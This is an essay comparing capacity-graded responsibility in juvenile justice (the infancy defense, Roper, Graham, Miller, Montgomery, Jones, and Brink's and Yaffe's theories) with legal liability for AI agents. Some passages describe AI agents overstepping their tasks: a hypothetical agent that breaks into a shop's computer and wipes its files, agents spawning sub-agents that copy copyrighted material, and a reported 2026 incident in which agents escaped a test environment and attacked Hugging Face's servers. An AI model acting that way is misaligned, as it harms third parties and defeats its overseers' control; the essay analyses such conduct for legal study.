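# Grading Responsibility by Capacity: Juvenile Justice, Developmental Science and AI Agents

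## How the law holds children and AI systems responsible today

The law demands less of children than of adults. A child who does wrong usually goes before a different court and gets a lighter sanction or none. The usual justification is that children are not yet as able as adults to foresee consequences, judge them and restrain themselves. Capacity-graded responsibility means holding an agent more or less responsible according to its measured abilities, and juvenile justice is its most developed example. AI agents are a newer candidate for this approach. They are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, often in many steps and with little supervision.

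### One act, four actors

Suppose someone guesses the password to a California bicycle shop's computer and deletes the customer records. The owner, who has never met the intruder, loses a month of bookings and pays a technician to rebuild the files.

If a 9-year-old did it, no criminal court will hear the case. A juvenile court won't either, because California's juvenile courts take children under twelve only for murder and a few violent sexual offenses. The shop can still sue the child, since California makes minors liable for their own wrongs. But a 9-year-old has too little money to be worth suing, so the shop will seek payment from the parents, who are liable by statute for their child's willful misconduct up to a cap.

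A 16-year-old would go to juvenile court, where a judge could order probation and repayment. The deletion could count as a felony, so a prosecutor could ask the judge to move the case to adult court, though that would be surprising for some lost bookings. The parents could still be liable up to the cap. An adult would go to ordinary criminal court and have to pay the full amount alone.

Now suppose that a marketing firm told an AI agent to collect contact details for local businesses, and the agent got into the shop's computer along the way and wiped the files. Nobody can charge the agent or sue it. The shop has to find a person or a company, perhaps the marketing firm or the agent's developer, and show why that defendant should answer. (Setting the children beside the agent is a way of sorting out the questions. It isn't legal doctrine.)

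"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four different things. The first is how much blame a wrongdoer deserves for an act, as distinct from whether they did it, which lawyers call culpability. The second is whether the actor can understand the accusation, help a lawyer and make the decisions a defendant has to make. This ability to take part in a case is called adjudicative competence. The third is whether the actor was careful enough, since anyone who falls below the law's standard of care is negligent. The fourth is who pays. Liability is a legal obligation to answer for harm, usually with money, and it can exist without blame.

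The answers often differ within a single case. The parents of the 9-year-old may owe the shop money although they did nothing wrong. An adult who was fully to blame for deleting the files may be too ill to stand trial a year later. A 16-year-old may fully understand the charge and still deserve less blame than an adult. For the AI agent, only the questions about care and payment have much of an answer at present, and lawyers ask both about somebody other than the agent.

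### Infancy, juvenile court and transfer

The oldest rule on children and blame is the infancy defense of the English common law, which American courts inherited. A child under seven could not commit a crime, and no evidence could show otherwise. From seven up to fourteen, the law presumed that a child lacked the capacity for crime, but a prosecutor could overturn this by proving that the child had understood the act and known it was wrong. Hiding evidence or lying about the act afterwards would help to prove that. From fourteen on, a young person had the same criminal capacity as an adult.

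The common law judged the youngest and oldest children by age alone and assessed those in between individually. In those assessments, courts considered only whether the child knew right from wrong. These rules did not excuse a boy of fifteen who knew that stealing was wrong but couldn't resist his friends.

States have since changed the ages and other details. California keeps a version of the middle band and treats a child under fourteen as incapable of crime unless there is clear proof that the child knew the act was wrong.

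Teenagers now receive most of their leniency from a separate institution, the juvenile court. Illinois opened the first one in Chicago in 1899, and nearly every other state followed within a generation. Its founders wanted to supervise and reform children, so a juvenile judge finds a child "delinquent" instead of convicting them, and orders a "disposition" instead of a sentence. Because the court was not supposed to punish, judges in many states concluded that the infancy defense did not apply there. California's judges concluded that it did, so a 13-year-old at the bicycle shop's keyboard could still rely on it. Juvenile courts also used their aim of helping children to justify informal procedures, until the Supreme Court gave children several of an adult defendant's procedural rights in *In re Gault* (1967).

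Transfer moves a young defendant's case from juvenile court to adult court. In most states a judge can order it after a hearing. Many legislatures also exclude certain serious crimes from juvenile court, and some let the prosecutor choose the court. A transferred 16-year-old stands trial as an adult and faces adult penalties. Where the exclusion is automatic, the charge alone sends the case to adult court, and no one has to consider the defendant's maturity first.

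### The present position of AI

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties or both, and the 9-year-old is one. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) distinguishes active legal persons from passive ones. Active legal persons, such as adults of sound mind, run their own affairs and are legally responsible for their actions. Passive legal persons, such as infants, hold rights that others must administer for them and aren't legally responsible for what they do. Children move from the passive category to the active one as they grow up.

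The law treats an AI agent as property, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*. It has no rights and owes no duties, so it incurs no liability of its own. Idaho and Utah have statutes that deny AI legal personhood. The closest existing comparison Mukherjee and Chang offer is with animals. Someone injured by an animal sues its owner or keeper, because the animal can't be a party to a lawsuit.

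One consequence sounds odd at first. If the law places duties only on persons, then an AI agent can't break the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares the demand that AI systems follow the law to a demand that cows or rocks follow it: no law now applies to them, so the demand is empty. (O'Keefe would change this by giving AI agents legal duties without rights, roughly the reverse of an infant's position.)

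This matters to the bicycle shop because the easiest way to make the marketing firm pay depends on someone else having committed a wrong. An employer pays for an employee's wrongs under a rule called respondeat superior, but O'Keefe points out that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong. An entity with no duties can't commit one. Calling the software an "agent" doesn't help the shop either. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the standard American definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf, and warn against applying rules for human agents directly to software. The parents of the 16-year-old, by contrast, pay because California attributes the child's willful misconduct to them, and a 16-year-old is capable of willful misconduct. The AI agent has committed no misconduct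 in the legal sense, so the shop has to find fault in what the firm or the developer did, or a defect in what the developer sold.

Mukherjee and Chang think that this search will often fail. In their example, a user asks a system for a report on market trends, and the system launches further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a general and lawful instruction, didn't know about the copying and had no practical way to supervise it. The developer will reply that the product has many lawful uses. Every human in the chain has a defense, and Mukherjee and Chang call the result an accountability chasm. The example is hypothetical, and a court might well be less patient with these defenses than they expect. But the worry is fair, because a rule that holds people responsible for their machines does little for a victim who can't prove a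 case against any of those people.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on this point came from a small dispute with Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveler could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after flying. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because a page on the same website, which the chatbot's reply had linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

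In February 2024, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found for a passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement price, which brought the order to $812.02 with interest and fees.

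Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and gave no reason. Rivers called this submission remarkable and wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Retellings often attribute that description to Air Canada itself. In Rivers's view, the chatbot was just a part of the website, and it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

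In terms of the four questions, the tribunal asked whether the company had been careful enough and then made it pay. It did not need to ask about the chatbot's abilities. The case was easy because the chatbot had only made a false statement about the airline's prices on the airline's own site. *Moffatt* is of limited help with the marketing firm's agent, which did something on a stranger's computer that the firm may never have imagined. As a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, it also does not bind California courts.

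### California's AB 316

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section was enacted through AB 316, a bill by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, whose *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signature on October 13, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the legislative history in the California Civil Code's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

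The bill was preventive. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for state senators, the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with such a defense, and cited *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt. Technet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable and on the fault of others. The committee disagreed with that reading in its analysis, but senators still amended the text on September 2, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* floor analysis. The enacted section expressly leaves defendants free to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, which are nearly the same subjects the objectors listed.

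The bar on this defense is narrower than the headlines suggested. If the bicycle shop sues, the marketing firm can't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself. It can still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent collecting phone numbers to delete files, or that the shop was careless with its password. The shop must also still prove every element of its case. Courts will have to decide where the barred argument about autonomy ends and the permitted one about foreseeability begins, because an agent's autonomy is often what makes its conduct hard to foresee.

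AB 316 also does not grade responsibility by capacity. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes systems with different levels of autonomy, but the same rule applies to all of them. Under this section, no responsibility moves to an AI agent as it grows more capable, whereas a child takes on responsibility from the parents as the child's abilities develop.

### After the attacks of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities and a hundred unidentified defendants, but not the agents. It alleges that hundreds of agents worked together for about two and a half days, and that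 OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and describes it as entirely foreseeable. No court has yet tested these allegations. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

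The state's emphasis on foreseeability fits current law. Because the agents are not defendants, the argument is about what the company knew and what it did about it.

Criminal blame is harder to place. Legal experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden because the agents acted autonomously and nothing suggested that anyone had designed them to hack (*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). FBI Director Kash Patel indicated to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes. If that holds, a company may pay for a serious intrusion while nobody is guilty of a crime. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some senators to change this by holding the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally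 liable. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, a leading developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

### The steps in grading responsibility

Juvenile justice has had to work out, one decision at a time, how children's accountability should depend on their capacities, and the same question arises for AI agents. Judges who sentence a juvenile must already weigh a list of factors. That list has to rest on a reason for leniency, which determines which capacities count. Someone must then measure those capacities, with behavior tests or brain scans, and apply findings about groups of young people to an individual defendant. A legislature must also choose the age at which protection ends.

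The next questions are which procedural rights should go with lighter responsibility and whether the accused can take part in the case at all. Civil courts must also decide how much care to expect of a child, and the same question arises for AI agents. After an accident involving an AI agent, someone must also work out what the system was capable of when it caused the harm, a task with no close counterpart in juvenile court. A legislature would need to know this before it could sensibly decide whether to give AI agents duties, sanctions or rights by degree.

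## What courts must weigh when they sentence a juvenile

The list of factors comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), one of five decisions on how severely states may punish people for crimes committed before turning eighteen. All five interpret the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The Court reads those words as banning punishment that is out of proportion to the offense by present-day standards of decency.

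When the justices decide whether a group should be exempt from a penalty, they usually look first at how many states forbid the penalty for that group and how often the other states use it. Then they judge for themselves how much blame members of the group deserve and whether the penalty serves any accepted purpose of punishment. Youth counts as mitigation, meaning it reduces the punishment an offender deserves without excusing the act. The Court did not consider in any of these cases whether the offender was too young to be guilty.

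### *Roper v. Simmons*

Christopher Simmons was 17 when he told two younger friends that he wanted to murder someone. He proposed to break into a house, tie up the victim and throw them off a bridge, and he assured his friends they could get away with it because they were minors. One of the friends dropped out. Simmons and the other, who was 15, broke into Shirley Crook's home at night, bound her and threw her from a railroad bridge into a river, where she drowned.

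Missouri's juvenile courts did not take 17-year-olds, so Simmons stood trial as an adult. His lawyer asked the jury to count his age in his favor. "Seventeen years old. Isn't that scary?" the prosecutor replied. The jury recommended death and the judge agreed.

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that no state may execute a person for a crime committed before the age of eighteen. The Court had already protected offenders under sixteen, but in 1989 it had allowed states to execute people for crimes committed at 16 or 17. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, counted thirty states that now forbade this. Twelve had no death penalty, and eighteen exempted juveniles from it. Five states had given up the juvenile death penalty since 1989, and none had brought it back. Only Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia had carried it out in the previous ten years.

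Kennedy based the moral judgment on the principle that the death penalty is only for the worst offenders. He argued that three differences between juveniles and adults mean courts can't reliably place any juvenile in that group.

One factor is immature judgment. Young people lack a sense of responsibility more often than adults do, and so they act rashly. This weakens the case for retribution, because punishment should match the offender's blame, and Kennedy considered rash conduct less blameworthy in a teenager than in an adult. It also weakens the case for deterrence, because a threat can only influence someone who thinks about it beforehand. Kennedy repeated an earlier opinion's view that teenagers almost never weigh the chance of execution before they act.

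Juveniles are also more susceptible to pressure from their friends and surroundings. Kennedy concluded that they have a stronger claim than adults to forgiveness for failing to escape a bad environment, which again bears on retribution. Part of this difference is legal rather than psychological, because the law doesn't let minors leave home or move to another town.

The last difference is that a juvenile's character is still forming. A terrible crime is weaker evidence of lasting depravity in a 17-year-old than in an adult, because most young people outgrow their recklessness. This counts against any penalty that permanently denies the offender another chance, so it became the main argument when the Court turned from executions to life sentences. But this argument is partly a prediction, and a person may change completely after an act for which they were fully to blame.

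### The dissents in *Roper* and Kennedy's answer

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with Kennedy about young people in general but did not think that a ban followed. She argued that even if the average 17-year-old murderer is less to blame than the average adult murderer, some 17-year-olds may be as much to blame as the adults whom juries sentence to death. She contrasted the ban with the Court's 2002 exemption for people with intellectual disabilities. That diagnosis requires proof that a person's abilities fall below a minimum, so everyone in the exempt group has the impairment that justifies the exemption. Being 17 does not prove a similar impairment, so a line at 18 would protect some mature offenders and leave some immature ones exposed to the death penalty. O'Connor wanted juries to weigh each defendant's maturity and legislatures to set the age limit, and she added that as a legislator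 she would have been inclined to choose 18.

Simmons's own case helped the dissenters. He had planned the killing, he had recruited boys younger than himself, and he had thought about punishment before he acted. (His lawyers on a later appeal, who called psychologists as witnesses, described him as very immature, very impulsive and easily manipulated, and complained that his jury had not heard this.)

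Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two others, disputed the Court's count of states. Only eighteen of the thirty-eight states with a death penalty, or 47 percent, exempted juveniles, and he thought states without one had expressed no opinion about juveniles in particular. Kennedy had relied on the rarity of juvenile executions, but Scalia thought this suggested that jurors already took youth seriously. He also argued that if a murder's brutality makes jurors overlook a defendant's youth, it should also make them overlook childhood abuse or poverty, which the Court let them weigh.

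Kennedy did not concede that any juvenile could deserve death, but he was willing to suppose that a rare one might. His answer was about the risk of mistakes. The horror of a murder could overwhelm the argument from youth even where the offender really was immature, and in this very trial the prosecutor had used youth as a reason for death. Kennedy added that even expert psychologists struggle to separate passing immaturity from what he called "irreparable corruption". Psychiatrists may not diagnose antisocial personality disorder in anyone under eighteen, so states should not ask jurors for a much graver verdict on a person's character. As for the age limit, he admitted that nobody changes overnight on a birthday. A line had to go somewhere, and society already uses eighteen for many purposes. (Some state courts have since extended similar protection to offenders over eighteen.)

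This is a fair reply to O'Connor, because no court can correct a mistaken execution, but a weaker one to Scalia. Kennedy gave only one example of youth being mishandled at trial, a prosecutor's speech, and did not explain why jurors should be worse at weighing youth than at weighing abuse.

### *Graham v. Florida*

Terrance Graham was 16 when he and three other teenagers tried to rob a restaurant in Jacksonville, Florida. One of the others hit the manager on the head with a metal bar. Graham pleaded guilty to armed burglary and attempted robbery and received probation, including a year in the county jail. According to the state, he joined two 20-year-old men in an armed home robbery 34 days before his eighteenth birthday. A new judge found that he had violated his probation and so had to sentence him for the original crimes.

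Florida's corrections department recommended at most four years in prison, and the prosecutor recommended thirty years for the burglary. The judge imposed life, telling Graham that he had evidently decided how he was going to live and that the court could do nothing more to help him. Florida had abolished parole, so the sentence meant life without parole.

In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that no state may impose life without parole on a juvenile who did not commit homicide. Six justices voted to overturn Graham's sentence, but only five supported the general rule. The Court had never before exempted a whole class of offenders from a penalty other than death.

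Thirty-seven states allowed the sentence, so state law was less help to Kennedy here. He relied instead on how rarely courts imposed it. The Court could find only 129 prisoners in the country serving life without parole for non-homicide crimes committed as juveniles, and 77 of them were in Florida. Twenty-six of the states that allowed the sentence did not use it.

In Kennedy's view, a juvenile who neither killed nor meant to kill has a "twice diminished moral culpability", once for age and once for the nature of the crime, so retribution could not justify life without parole. Deterrence failed for the same reason as in *Roper*. Prison also has two purposes that an execution raises less directly, incapacitation (protecting the public by locking up the offender) and rehabilitation. Kennedy agreed that Graham was dangerous and that the state could imprison him for some time. But to lock him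 up forever on that ground, a judge had to know that he would always be dangerous, and that prediction is doubtful when a person's character is still unformed. By imposing a sentence with no possible release, the state also gives up on rehabilitation, and some prisons even withhold education and counseling from inmates who can never leave.

Life without parole is also a harsher penalty for the young, because a 16-year-old who receives it will usually spend many more years in prison than a 75-year-old will.

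Florida had to give Graham "some meaningful opportunity to obtain release" by showing maturity and reform, though it did not have to promise to release him. The state must therefore judge an offender's character after he has had time to change, rather than on the day of sentencing. It may still keep him in prison for life if he never changes.

Chief Justice John Roberts cast the sixth vote for Graham. He thought the sentence excessive for what Graham had done but saw no need for a rule covering everyone. He gave the example of a 17-year-old who had raped an 8-year-old girl and left her to die under a pile of rocks. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, objected that the Court had only ever applied such bans to the death penalty and was now overriding the laws of most states. He also argued that some of the research cited to the Court weakened the majority's case, because it distinguished teenagers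 who pass through a delinquent phase from a smaller group who keep offending, and treated violence as a sign of the smaller group.

Kennedy answered that courts can't pick out the few incorrigible juveniles accurately enough to justify a case-by-case approach. He added that young defendants often mistrust their lawyers and make poor decisions about their own defense, so a judge assessing a juvenile's character may be relying on a flawed court record.

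### The factors in *Miller v. Alabama*

The next two offenders were both 14. Kuntrell Jackson went with two other boys to rob a video store in Arkansas and learned on the way that one of them had a shotgun. He stayed outside for most of the robbery and came in shortly before that boy shot and killed the clerk. In Alabama, Evan Miller and a friend spent an evening drinking and smoking marijuana with a neighbor, then beat him with a baseball bat and set fire to his trailer. The neighbor died. In both states, the law required a sentence of life without parole, regardless of the judge's view of the boy.

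The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a state may not make life without parole mandatory for a juvenile, though a judge could still impose it for murder. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied on two lines of cases. *Roper* and *Graham* had established that children are less to blame than adults and more likely to change. Older death penalty cases had established that a judge or jury must consider a defendant as an individual before imposing a death sentence. Since *Graham* had compared life without parole for a juvenile to a death sentence, Kagan required the same individual consideration.

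She listed what a mandatory sentence stops a judge from considering:

1. The offender's age and what usually goes with it, including "immaturity, impetuosity, and failure to appreciate risks and consequences", in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. Alabama*.
2. The offender's family and home, which a child usually can't escape, however brutal they are.
3. The circumstances of the killing, including how far the offender took part and what pressure came from family or friends.
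4. The chance that the offender would have faced a lesser charge or conviction but for the handicaps of youth in dealing with police, prosecutors and defense lawyers.
5. The possibility of rehabilitation.

Most of the list restates *Roper*'s three differences as questions about one person. The item on police and lawyers, however, has no bearing on how much blame the offender deserves for the killing. A 14-year-old who talks carelessly to detectives or turns down a good plea offer may be convicted of a more serious offense than an adult who committed the same act. Kagan was asking judges to use sentencing to correct for poor adjudicative competence earlier in the case.

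Kagan showed how the factors might apply. Jackson had neither fired the gun nor, on the evidence, planned to kill anyone, and he came from a violent family. Miller's stepfather abused him, and his mother was addicted to drugs and alcohol. He had been in and out of foster care and had tried to kill himself four times, first at age six. But Kagan did not weight or rank the factors, or explain what a judge should do when they conflict, as they might when a boy from a terrible home did most of the killing. She predicted that proper occasions for the sentence would be "uncommon".

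Roberts replied for the four dissenters that a sentence can't be unusual when more than 2,000 prisoners are serving it under laws most states have passed. He accepted that teenagers are different but thought legislatures should decide what to do about it. Justice Samuel Alito objected to the word "children" because the majority's rule also covered a 17-and-a-half-year-old who bombs a crowded shopping mall, and guaranteed even that offender a chance to ask for a lighter sentence.

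Kagan replied that the numbers mattered less because the Court was requiring a procedure, not banning a penalty. She also doubted that the statutes showed much, because in many states one law sent young defendants to adult court and another set the penalty for adult murderers. No legislature had necessarily decided that a 14-year-old should die in prison. This is a good point about Jackson and Miller, but it doesn't answer Alito's example of the bomber, since a legislature might well have had such an offender in mind.

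### *Montgomery* and *Jones*

Henry Montgomery was 17 when he killed a deputy sheriff in Louisiana in 1963, and his life sentence was automatic. He had spent almost fifty years in prison when the Court decided *Miller*. Whether the decision could help him depended on whether its rule was substantive or procedural. A new substantive rule governs which punishments a state may impose on which people, and it applies even to sentences that became final long ago. A new procedural rule governs how a court must reach its decision and usually applies only to later cases.

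In *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that *Miller*'s rule was substantive. Kennedy, again writing for the majority, said that *Miller* not only required a hearing but also ruled out life without parole for every juvenile except the rare one whose crime reflects permanent incorrigibility, meaning that the offender can never reform. States could comply by letting prisoners sentenced in violation of *Miller* apply for parole instead of resentencing them. Kennedy also wrote that *Miller* did not require judges to make a formal finding of incorrigibility, a statement that later led to disputes.

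Scalia, in dissent, said that the majority was rewriting *Miller*, which had expressly required only a process. He also thought the new test impossible to apply, because no judge could determine decades later whether a 17-year-old had been incorrigible in 1963. He suspected the majority of indirectly abolishing life without parole for juveniles. Outside the Court, Denniston (2016), in *Opinion analysis*, also read the decision as demanding, describing a test that depended on whether prosecutors could prove to a judge that a youth was beyond reform. Montgomery left prison on parole in 2021, aged 75.

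Five years after *Montgomery*, the Court relaxed the standard by ruling that a judge need not find a juvenile permanently incorrigible before sentencing him to life without parole. Brett Jones was 15 in 2004 when he stabbed his grandfather to death in Mississippi during a quarrel that began over Jones's girlfriend. He too received a mandatory life sentence, and *Miller* entitled him to a new hearing. The judge accepted that he could choose a lesser sentence, considered factors relevant to Jones's culpability and again imposed life without parole, according to a case summary by publicdefenders.us. He made no finding that Jones was permanently incorrigible.

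In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a judge need not find a juvenile permanently incorrigible before sentencing him to life without parole. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion made the judge's discretion both necessary and sufficient. It relied on *Miller*'s description of its own rule as a process and on Justice Kennedy's statement in *Montgomery v. Louisiana* that *Miller* required no formal finding. It also cited the death penalty cases on which Justice Kagan had modeled *Miller*, where the sentencer must be free to consider mitigating facts but need not make a particular finding about them. Jones's lawyers had asked, as a fallback, for an explanation on the record from which an appeal court could infer that the judge thought him incorrigible. The majority refused that too, reasoning that a judge who has discretion and hears a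 lawyer argue about youth will inevitably consider it.

The Constitution now does not require much of the sentencing judge. The law must leave room for a lesser sentence, and the defense must be able to present evidence about the offender's age, home and prospects. A judge who refused on principle to consider youth might still violate the Eighth Amendment. But no judge has to go through *Miller*'s factors one by one, give any of them a particular weight, or explain the result, so an appeals court has little to review.

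In *Jones v. Mississippi*, Sotomayor (2021) wrote for the three dissenters, including Kagan, that the majority "guts" both earlier decisions. She argued that if the Constitution forbids this sentence for juveniles who can change, someone has to decide whether the juvenile in court is one of them. Jones's grandmother, the murdered man's widow, had testified on Jones's behalf. Kavanaugh replied that discretion was already making the sentence rare, and that new hearings in Mississippi had reduced the number of juveniles serving it by about three-quarters.

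Sotomayor has the better reading of *Montgomery*. Prisoners whose sentences were already final benefited from *Miller* only because its rule protected a class of offenders, and that protection is weak if nobody has to decide who belongs to the class. Kavanaugh's reading of *Miller* is at least as good as hers, since Kagan's opinion in that case required sentencers to follow a process.

Kavanaugh also noted that states may go further, and more than half of them now forbid life without parole for juveniles altogether. Before *Jones*, the Juvenile Law Center's *The Supreme Court and the Transformation of Juvenile Sentencing* found that some legislatures had adopted the spirit of *Miller* and *Graham*, while others seemed to be ignoring or evading them. *Miller*'s list therefore matters most in states that have chosen to give it legal force.

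### How far the decisions rest on science

Kennedy's opinion in *Roper* does not mention the brain, although people often describe these cases as a triumph of brain science. He wrote that "any parent knows" about immature judgment and that scientific and sociological studies "tend to confirm" it, citing one article on reckless behavior in adolescence. He supported the point about outside pressure with an article by the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and the law professor Elizabeth Scott, and the point about unformed character with a 1968 book by the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson. He cited Steinberg and Scott again for the claims that most teenagers stop offending as they mature and that experts can't reliably identify the exceptions. He took the rule about personality disorder from the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual.

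Brain science first appeared in *Graham*, in a single sentence. Kennedy wrote that the parts of the brain involved in controlling behavior continue to mature through late adolescence, citing briefs from the American Medical Association and the American Psychological Association. The sentence explained why the Court had no reason to reconsider *Roper* and established nothing new about Graham himself. Kagan went a little further in *Miller*, writing that the earlier decisions had rested on science and social science as well as common sense. She added in a footnote that the evidence had since become stronger, quoting the psychologists' brief on impulse control and planning. In *Montgomery*, the Court repeated these conclusions without new research. The majority in *Jones* argued almost entirely about what the earlier opinions meant.

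These opinions rest more on precedent, state practice and moral judgment than on developmental research. The justices had described teenagers as immature and easily influenced in cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and Kennedy quoted those cases alongside the studies. *Graham v. Florida* (Birckhead, 2010) traces Kennedy's view of childhood partly to decisions on the separation of church and state. The majority also counted state laws and sentences, though the counts were close enough in every case for the dissenters to read them the other way. The deciding factor was the majority's moral judgment that people with these traits deserve less punishment. Research can show that a 16-year-old is more impulsive than a 30-year-old, but not how much shorter the prison sentence should be as a result.

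Scalia objected in *Roper* that the majority had picked the studies it liked, and that no one had tested them in a trial. He pointed out that the American Psychological Association had told the Court in *Roper* that people under eighteen lack adult responsibility, but had told it in an earlier abortion case that 14- and 15-year-olds reason about moral dilemmas much as adults do. Kennedy did not respond. Psychologists have since answered that a teenager can reason well in a calm setting and still lack psychosocial maturity, which means self-control, resistance to peer pressure and regard for the future.

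One scientific claim that would be hard to replace with common sense is that experts can't tell which young offenders will never reform. Without it, Kennedy would have had much less to say against O'Connor's proposal to judge each 17-year-old individually. But the claim supports banning a punishment for all juveniles much better than it supports giving each one a hearing. After *Jones*, a judge may send a 15-year-old murderer to prison for life without deciding whether he can change, a question *Roper* had treated as too difficult for psychologists.

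## Choosing a reason to reduce responsibility

Justice O'Connor objected in *Roper* that some 17-year-olds are as much to blame as adults. Her objection is serious if young people deserve leniency because they are immature, as most people assume. But someone who thinks they deserve it for another reason, such as having no vote, can agree with O'Connor that some 17-year-olds are as mature as adults and still want lighter sentences for all of them.

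The reason for reducing responsibility determines what a court has to find out. If the reason is immaturity, someone must measure maturity or pick an age that tracks it reasonably well. If the reason is that the defendant is too young to vote, the court needs a birth certificate but no psychological evidence.

### The capacity view

Elizabeth Scott and Laurence Steinberg, whose work Kennedy cited in *Roper*, defended the usual answer in their 2003 article "Blaming Youth". They argued that a teenager who commits a crime is responsible for it, but less so than an adult, and therefore deserves a lighter sentence rather than an acquittal. The three differences between juveniles and adults identified in *Roper* belong to the same tradition.

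Brink (2019), in *The Moral Asymmetry of Juvenile and Adult Offenders*, works out what "less responsible" means. Punishment, on this account, should be proportional to what the offender deserves, and desert is the product of two things:

$P \propto D = W \times R$

Here P is punishment, D is desert, W is how wrong the act was and R is how responsible the offender was for it. Because the formula multiplies W by R, a person with no responsibility for an act deserves no punishment for it, however wrong it was.

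Brink works out what R consists of by looking at the excuses that criminal law already accepts. Insanity excuses people because their own capacities fail them, and duress because someone else's threat takes away a fair chance to act on their own judgment. So responsibility seems to need both capacity and opportunity. Brink calls the opportunity "situational control" and the capacity "normative competence", which has a cognitive part (recognizing what morality and the law require) and a volitional part (making one's conduct fit that knowledge). A serious failure of either part, or of situational control, excuses the offender, because punishment is fair only for someone who had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong.

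Older teenagers fall short mainly in experience and in volitional capacity, which requires psychosocial maturity. The infancy defense did not excuse a boy who knew that stealing was wrong but couldn't resist pressure from his friends. Brink counts his difficulty as a partial excuse, which varies in degree because these capacities do.

Brink accepts that a rigid line at 18 needs practical arguments: that age tracks maturity fairly well, that very mature juveniles are rare and hard to identify, and that punishing too much is a worse mistake than punishing too little. Brink would prefer a presumption that 16- and 17-year-olds stay in juvenile court unless a judge finds that a particular one is as culpable as an adult. Younger children would always stay there.

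Brink also doubts that a 17-year-old should get a discount for crimes such as murder or torture, because recognizing them as wrong takes so little moral skill. This fits poorly with the rest of the theory, because recognizing wrongs isn't the main difficulty for older teenagers. A boy who knows that murder is wrong may still have poor self-control.

### Yaffe's argument from the vote

The philosopher Gideon Yaffe wants a reason for leniency that covers everyone under eighteen, including Christopher Simmons. In his 2018 book *The Age of Culpability*, he argues that capacity can't be that reason, because some juveniles are as mature as adults. He also asks readers to suppose that girls mature two years earlier than boys. Anyone who bases leniency on capacity should then be willing to extend it to boys until eighteen but to girls only until sixteen. Yaffe finds that policy laughable and concludes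 that capacity was never the real reason for treating young people leniently.

His own argument has five steps, which Brink sets out roughly like this:

1. Offenders are criminally culpable to the extent that their acts show them failing to recognize, weigh or respond properly to the legal reasons against those acts.
2. The punishment they deserve depends on that culpability.
3. The weight of a legal reason for a particular person depends partly on how much say that person has over the law.
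4. Children have less say than adults, mainly because they can't vote.
5. The same crime therefore shows a smaller failing in a child, and the child deserves less punishment.

Suppose the legal reason not to steal has a weight of 10 for an adult and 7 for a child, and each steals because they treat it as if it weighed 2. The adult has undervalued the reason by 8 and the child by only 5. The calculation doesn't include maturity, so a sensible 17-year-old gets the same reduction as a reckless one.

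The third step is unusual. Yaffe supports it with the example of a tiddlywinks club whose members choose how much to pay in dues and get a say in proportion. The club then decides that everyone must wear a bow tie. A member who paid in full can't complain that this isn't his rule, but one who paid nothing perhaps can. This makes it plausible that helping to make a rule removes one complaint against it. It is less clear why the obligation to wear the tie should weaken steadily as a member's dues go down.

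An obvious response is to give children the vote and then punish them as adults. Yaffe can't reply that they are too immature to vote, because that would base leniency on capacity again. He argues instead that parents are entitled to shape their children's values, so if children voted, parents would have more say over the law than people without children. Morse (2020), in *Against the Received Wisdom*, finds this needlessly complicated, since parents passed on their values in countries where nobody could vote. The simpler explanation, he argues, is that children need guidance because they lack judgment and experience. Brink adds that even if a country gave 8-year-olds the vote, it would still be wrong to punish them as adults.

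### Four people who commit the same robbery

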